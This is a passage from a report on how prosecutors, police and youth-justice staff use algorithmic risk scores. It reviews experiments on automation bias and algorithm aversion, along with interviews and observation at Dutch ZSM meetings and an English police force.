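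Selten and colleagues argue that officers who compare advice with their own knowledge may catch a faulty recommendation, but they will not catch one that repeats their own prejudice, and they may reject a fair one because it contradicts them. The Dutch ministry hoped that a score would correct an official's tunnel vision about a young suspect. If prosecutors behave like these officers, a green square will have the least effect on those with tunnel vision.

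### When people follow too much and when too little

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) suggests that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. It compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in a task unrelated to criminal justice. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often. The study classes every such rejection as algorithm aversion, although some participants may have felt sure of their own answer and would have ignored a colleague too.

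Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In six experiments, lay people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference applied when they compared two outside advisers, and it weakened when the alternative to the algorithm was their own judgement. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

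Differences in how strongly people hold their own view explain much of the conflict. People with little to go on tend to rely on the score, while those with experience of similar cases discount a score that contradicts it. If that "experience" is a stereotype, the result is selective adherence. No single experiment varied all of these factors, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits the police officers, the teachers and the professional forecasters.

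*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased overreliance, and lists the type of task and the level of automation as indicators of which error will dominate. Selten and colleagues add that automation bias occurs mainly in fields where people have long used very reliable systems, such as aviation. Pilots see almost every day that the autopilot works, whereas officials who used Preselect Recidive for twelve years seldom learned whether a colour had been right. They could have come to depend on it out of habit, without evidence that it was reliable.

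Two people in the same ZSM meeting could therefore make opposite errors. A prosecutor with four minutes and one police report may rely too much on a yellow square because she has little other information, while a police officer who has known the family for years may wrongly dismiss a green one.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that people are typically wrong about when and how to depart from a score, and that their discretion can add new inconsistency and bias. Experiments with lay participants support this fairly well. The claim is less secure for professionals, because Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that some judges did better than the algorithm by using information it lacked. Most laboratory participants never receive such information.

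### Remedies that researchers have tested

One possible safeguard is to have officials judge the case before they see the score. Green and Chen (2019) tested this in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, using lay participants who predicted the behaviour of defendants and loan applicants. In one version, participants made a prediction first and could revise it after seeing the score. Other versions added explanations or feedback. Almost every version made predictions more accurate. In every version, however, participants did not learn to rely on the score more when it was right and less when it was wrong, and their use of it remained biased.

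Recording a first judgement in a decision log would still be worthwhile, but the Dutch police officers trusted advice less when it contradicted their view. Hiding the colour until a prosecutor has entered her own choice could therefore reduce automation bias but also strengthen tunnel vision.

Warnings have often failed to stop people from relying on algorithms. Green and Chen cite earlier experiments in which people relied on algorithms even after reading that their accuracy was low, and trusted random numbers when the experimenters described them as accurate. These results cast doubt on the written warning that the Wisconsin court relied on and the work instruction on doubtful variables that the Dutch ministry promised. A warning tied to the case, such as "This boy is yellow because of his brother", might work better than "use with care" because it gives an official a specific claim to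 check.

**Explanations** had no significant effect on trust in the experiment by Selten and colleagues. A 2025 study of a predictive policing tool, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested explanations in words and in pictures on lay users and 12 retired Dutch police officers. No form of explanation produced appropriate trust, which the study defines as following correct recommendations and refusing incorrect ones. Twelve officers are too few to rule out a useful effect. The researchers recruited retired officers because serving ones hesitated to take part during the debate over the EU's AI Act.

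Explanations can even do harm. Selten and colleagues cite an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which explanations persuaded users to follow incorrect recommendations, and another by Ribeiro and colleagues in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes. The difference may lie in what the explanation contains. The police officers read that robbers often flee by motorway, which is a reason to follow the advice. A list of the ten facts behind a boy's score would show what the score was based on, and his mother could use it to find any incident wrongly attributed to him.

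The evidence that written reasons reduce automation bias is indirect. *Computer Says No* and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* both cite research in which people who had to account for their decisions examined them more thoroughly and showed less automation bias. Written reasons make officials accountable only if somebody reads them. Having to give reasons may also push officials towards the choice that is easiest to defend, which Albright's findings in Kentucky suggest is often the official recommendation.

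West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but this does not show that training caused the difference, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point and the academy selects its students. The cadets were also no more willing than the public to accept good advice. Training that only teaches distrust could lead a ZSM official to reject good advice instead of following bad advice.

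Feedback helped people predict reoffending but did little to improve their use of advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that lay people predicted reoffending surprisingly well in an experiment that told them after each case whether they had been right, and considerably worse in studies that did not. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants the true outcome after every case, but this did not make them follow the machine's advice more, even when its early advice had been mostly correct. Officials in youth justice would have to wait years to learn whether a young suspect had reoffended.

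Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also found that paying people for correct predictions did not make them more responsive to the advice, but paying them to follow it did. An organisation may influence its officials more by praising agreement with the score, or making disagreement tedious, than by making any improvement to the score.

### From the laboratory to a real suspect

Many participants in these experiments had never decided anything about a suspect, and online workers may barely read the cases. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked lay people to predict rearrests and found that they spent less than ten seconds on most cases. Participants also often predicted rearrest while putting its probability well below 50%, so such answers are not carefully considered judgements.

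The written cases are also too tidy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that participants usually receive a few relevant facts in the same order each time, whereas a judge has to find them among police reports and victims' statements. This could distort the results in either direction. A tidy profile makes it easier to notice a wrong score, but it leaves out the remorse, school report or family history that might justify departing from the score.

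In most experiments, participants make a prediction, while officials have to decide what to do. A prosecutor, like Virginia's judges with young defendants, may accept the forecast and still choose a milder option.

Decisions about written cases don't affect real suspects or their families. Participants lose a few cents at most for ignoring a red square, whereas a prosecutor who ignores one may have to explain herself if the boy later stabs somebody, and one who follows a wrong score may send an investigator into a family's home. The participants also had no colleague who could point out, for example, that the suspect's brother moved out last year. Even the randomised trial in Dane County, where the defendants were real, tested judges who decided alone. Selten and colleagues acknowledge that police officers often work in small teams and under pressure to decide quickly, which may change how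 they use advice.

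## Interviews and observation: how officials describe their use of scores

Teeuwen and Malsch (2017), in *Licht Verstandelijk Beperkte jongeren in de strafprocedure*, watched officials handle real cases at ZSM for five days in each of two large Dutch cities, whereas participants in experiments usually read a short case on their own. They also read 30 police reports on suspects aged 12 to 23 and interviewed 17 police officers, prosecutors, judges, lawyers, Board staff and probation officers. They wanted to know whether officials recognise suspects with a mild intellectual disability, not to measure the effect of the risk score, and they warn that their numbers are too small to generalise from. But they describe who mentioned the score, what else officials knew and how much time officials had.

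### Two minutes for each suspect

Large monitors in the ZSM room listed every new case. They marked suspects under 18 separately and showed each one's police score on a scale from 0 to 20, so everyone in the room could see the score before anyone discussed the suspect. After that, the two cities worked differently.

| | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| How the organisations conferred | Together at a table every morning | A coordinator took the file from desk to desk |
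| Suspects in custody, all ages | About 40 in an hour and a half | About 65 in a 14-hour day |
| Where the suspects were | In cells at other police stations | In cells in the same building |

In the first city, this works out at an average of just over two minutes per suspect. The police described the alleged offence, the evidence and any record. If the Board already knew a young suspect, it added what it had on file, and either the Board or the police read out the score. The prosecutor then asked questions and led the discussion towards a provisional outcome, such as Halt. The average includes adults, and some young suspects may have had longer. Even so, two minutes is hardly enough time to open the detailed report, follow a branch of the decision tree and phone a school.

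Time pressure gives a score an advantage over other information. An official can say "high" in a second, but needs a minute to explain that the score is high because of a former tenant, and longer to find that out. At the time of the study, officials had to assess a case within six hours of the arrest, a limit that rose to nine hours in March 2017. Young suspects also came in steadily. The police held 21,608 minors for questioning in 2018, or nearly 60 a day, according to *Minderjarigen in een politiecel*, a report by the RSJ, a Dutch advisory council on criminal justice.

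In the second city, most cases had no joint meeting. The coordinator collected information from each organisation and passed it to a prosecution assistant, who read the police reports and discussed the case with a prosecutor. The organisations consulted each other only about more serious cases. The government's assurance that the partners in the meeting weighed the score therefore fits the first city better. In the second, a Board employee who doubted a score would not normally have been present when the prosecutor decided. However, the prosecution assistant there had read the police reports, which officials in the first city's meetings usually had little time to do.

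The prosecutor did not meet the suspect at this stage, and the Board usually did not either. Lawyers were not among the organisations in the room, although in the second city they could call a special number with questions about a client's case. The boy's account reached the prosecutor mainly through the police report of his questioning. Teeuwen and Malsch cite research by Malsch and colleagues which found that such reports covered only about a quarter of what was said, and often distorted it. A 15-year-old could not waive his right to a lawyer or another trusted adult during questioning, but nobody had mentioned the housemate registrations, so that person could hardly challenge them.

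Halt was also missing from the list of organisations with a fixed desk in the room. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid later told parliament that Halt had been able to join the ZSM locations since 2017. Until then, officials apparently chose between diversion and prosecution without Halt present, although it carried out the diversion.

### What the officials heard about a girl who kicked a stranger

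One case shows how the score came up in conversation. The police reported that a girl had kicked somebody in the leg, which she denied. The Board described her as a worrying girl who had lived in a closed institution, was under a supervision order and had a high score. The prosecutor wanted witnesses questioned and expected to summon her, though the case would probably end in a settlement out of court.

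Her file also showed that she went to a special school for children with an intellectual disability, but nobody mentioned this. She had just been shouting at her boyfriend when a stranger a few metres away burst out laughing at a friend's story. Teeuwen and Malsch think she believed he was laughing at her. People with her disability often misread such situations and feel threatened.

The score came at the end of a list of worrying facts, so the prosecutor might have made the same choice without it. But the prosecutor could not weigh the score against the rest of the file without hearing what was in it, and did not hear the fact that best explained the kick.

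In another case, the police suspected two 14-year-old boys of stealing a bicycle or handling stolen goods. They had scores of 16 and 17, partly because of earlier nuisance and vandalism. A friend had advertised the bicycle online and asked them to take it to the buyer, who turned out to be its owner. They were to ask for 150 euros and would get nothing themselves. Both boys went to a school for pupils with learning difficulties, and they seemed not to have understood what they were part of. Their scores may have been accurate forecasts, but an official who saw only the scores might have taken them for experienced thieves.

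A low score created a different problem, because first-time suspects with low scores and minor offences did not reach the Board. One lawyer guessed that officials missed the disability in 80% of first offenders who had one. Officials are supposed to use other information to correct a misleading score, but they collect much of it only if the score is medium or high, so they may not find out that a low score is wrong.

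The boy with the stolen phone would also have been unlucky because he had a yellow square but no history of his own, so the Board would probably have had no information about him. If it did know his family, that might well have been through his brother, whom the score already counted.

### Why staff departed from the score in the Dutch pilots

Dutch researchers once counted departures from the police score, before the tool went into national use. Nauta and Loef (2010), in *Evaluatie pilot landelijk instrumentarium jeugdstrafrechtketen*, studied a trial in parts of the Rotterdam and Utrecht police regions in 2009 and 2010. They held 42 interviews with people from the organisations involved and analysed the case register. The police still filled in an early version of the score by hand, which took about 26 minutes per youth.

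In about a third of the cases, staff carried out a different follow-up assessment from the one the police score prescribed. Nauta and Loef found that staff usually had good reasons, but the examples in the study have little to do with doubts about the score. The Board investigated some low-scoring youths because the prosecutor had decided to prosecute them, and did not investigate some high-scoring youths because the prosecutor had dropped the case. The share of cases in which staff departed from the score may therefore overstate how independently they judged it.

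These examples are also relevant to whether a score could push a boy towards prosecution. In these cases the prosecutor's decision determined the assessment, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are all cases in which staff departed from the score. In the other two thirds, the score and the prosecutor's decision agreed, and the count cannot show which came first.

A second trial followed in the winter of 2010 to 2011, and Nauta and Loef (2011) held another 41 interviews for their evaluation, *Evaluatie pilot landelijk instrumentarium jeugdstrafrechtketen. Situatie tot 15 januari 2011*. This time the Board was to assess every youth who was prosecuted, whatever the police score. Staff departed from the Board's own risk profile or from the decision rules in about a quarter of cases, sometimes because they had noticed a real fault. For example, the police score could count too few offences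 if an officer had put several in one report, and staff then ordered an assessment that the rules did not require. Other departures were mistakes by Board investigators who did not know the rules well enough.

In both trials, the police said that the instruments did not help them in their own work, though they saw a benefit for cooperation with the other organisations. In the second trial, most organisations thought that the instruments gave their decisions a better scientific basis. That belief may make people less willing to disagree with a score. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid encourages it in the manual's foreword, which tells Board staff that structured instruments generally predict better than a clinician's judgement, however "experienced" (the ministry's quotation marks) the clinician. A new employee who has read this needs some confidence to say in a meeting that a red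 square is wrong.

### "It was there. Why didn't you do it?"

Blame is a major theme in interviews at an English police force, but there is little about it in the Dutch studies. For *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven people at the force in 2018, for about an hour each. They included a chief inspector, a neighbourhood sergeant and two officers who supervised known offenders. All seven were "power users", who had adopted the software early or used it heavily, so they probably liked it more than their colleagues did.

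The software ranks the suspects and convicted offenders in the force's database, most of whom are presumably adults. It multiplies each person's predicted risk of reoffending by a harm score, which is the total of the points for their past offences, with 100 for a murder and 40 for a burglary. Officers use the ranking to decide whom to watch, arrest or help first. They can also use the software to open the case files behind a score.

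The officers welcomed the scores because they could not watch everybody and were afraid of missing someone dangerous. But the scores also made them afraid of being blamed for not acting on a high one. The chief inspector imagined somebody saying after an incident, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" An officer who left a high-scoring person alone could at least show that the police had looked at the score and made a decision. Marciniak concludes that officers had to justify their decisions by reference to the scores, especially when they chose to ignore a score.

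This fear does not depend on how well the score predicts. Suppose a prosecutor is convinced that a boy with a red square will stay out of trouble. If she sends him to Halt and he robs somebody a month later, anyone can look up the score and ask why she disregarded it. If she orders an unnecessary investigation, nobody will find out, because a boy who then stays out of trouble looks like a success. She may therefore follow the score even when she believes it is wrong, unless her employer defends well-reasoned decisions that turn out badly.

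Albright thinks lenient recommendations had the opposite effect on judges in Kentucky, protecting them from blame. Officials at ZSM share the responsibility, but the fear could still be strong there because everyone in the room has seen the score on the monitor.

### Scores that officers already agreed with

The English officers did check scores. The chief inspector described a woman who was on the force's most wanted list because an arrest had raised her score. The police had arrested her with more than 20 others in a murder inquiry but never charged her. Officers read her records and took her off the list. In another case, a neighbour reported that one brother had threatened another, and the officers who attended saw no great danger. A high score led a colleague to look at the history of the brother who had made the threat, whom the chief inspector called a "young kid". The police then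 took much stricter precautions.

In both decisions, the police weighed the score in the ordinary sense of the word. In the first case they used the file to correct the score, and in the second they went back to the file because of the score. Having the files on the same system helped. The officers also had a reason to look because the scores surprised them.

Most high scores did not surprise the officers, who often already knew the people at the top of the list and felt that the score confirmed their opinion. They had little reason to check those scores, so an error that fitted their expectations could easily go unnoticed. Experiments find similar selective adherence, in which people follow advice that matches what they already believe. The interviews suggest that officers in this position feel as if two sources agree. But the two are often not independent, because repeated police registrations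 both make a boy known to officers and raise his score.

Once officers regard somebody as high risk, they may also take his minor offences more seriously. The manager who introduced the software said the police might give priority to a suspect wanted only for shoplifting because he was "a really nasty individual". By the same reasoning, officers could treat the theft of a phone as serious if they considered the young suspect high risk.

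The English officers still had plenty of room for their own judgement, although the legal scholar Strikwerda (2023) warns in *Predictive identification als een moreel ondoorzichtig panopticon* that predictive tools may reduce it. They filtered the list by area, age or type of offence, and the sergeant defended local concerns that the scores did not reflect, such as drug users on the street. But they used much of this freedom to manage their limited time. When new names appeared and nobody was available to deal with them, the chief inspector chose on "gut instinct". He could depart from a score without considering whether it was right, as could the Nebraska officers who had run out of shelter beds.

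Other staff work around scores. Marciniak cites studies by Robinson and by Hannah-Moffat and colleagues in which people who supervised offenders adjusted the information they entered until the score matched their own opinion, sometimes to prevent what they saw as racial bias. He also cites research, including a study by Brayne and Christin, in which patrol officers resisted predictions about places because they doubted the software. When staff adjust a score, the records show them agreeing with it, as in Nebraska, so interviews may be the only way to discover the adjustment.

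### Why people misjudge their own independence

Marciniak finds that the officers kept their professional judgement, but he relies on what they told him and suggests that future researchers also observe the meetings. The officers were enthusiasts, keen to explain their work, and were unlikely to describe themselves as copying a computer. They knew only in general terms how the model produced the scores, although it was fairly simple and the force had provided an explanation. They trusted the scores mainly because the results seemed plausible. The Dutch data protection authority expects an official to know how a selection works, and even these power users might not have met that standard.

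People remember exceptions better than routine. The chief inspector could describe the woman whom the police took off the list, but nobody has a story about the many ordinary cases in which the score and the decision matched. If a researcher asks officials whether they ever disagree with a score, they can truthfully say yes and give a vivid example, but the researcher learns almost nothing about how often they disagree.

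Staff in the Dutch pilots may have misjudged even how long an assessment took. Board investigators told Nauta and Loef that the new short assessment took no longer than the old one, or even saved time, but the hours they logged pointed to a slight increase. There were few logs, so the investigators may have been right. A score's influence is harder to check than time, because a prosecutor who has already seen a score of 16 cannot find out what she would have thought without it. She remembers the reasons she gave, but those may have occurred to her because of the score.

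Observation avoids some of these problems, but observers can change the behaviour they came to study. During the study in the two cities, a Board employee looked up a boy's IQ just for the researchers. A prosecution assistant handed them another suspect's file and called that suspect a hopeless case. The researchers thought the file pointed to an intellectual disability and explained what they were studying. The assistant had already handled the file but reconsidered it only when they asked about it, and then arranged for someone to examine the suspect for a disability.
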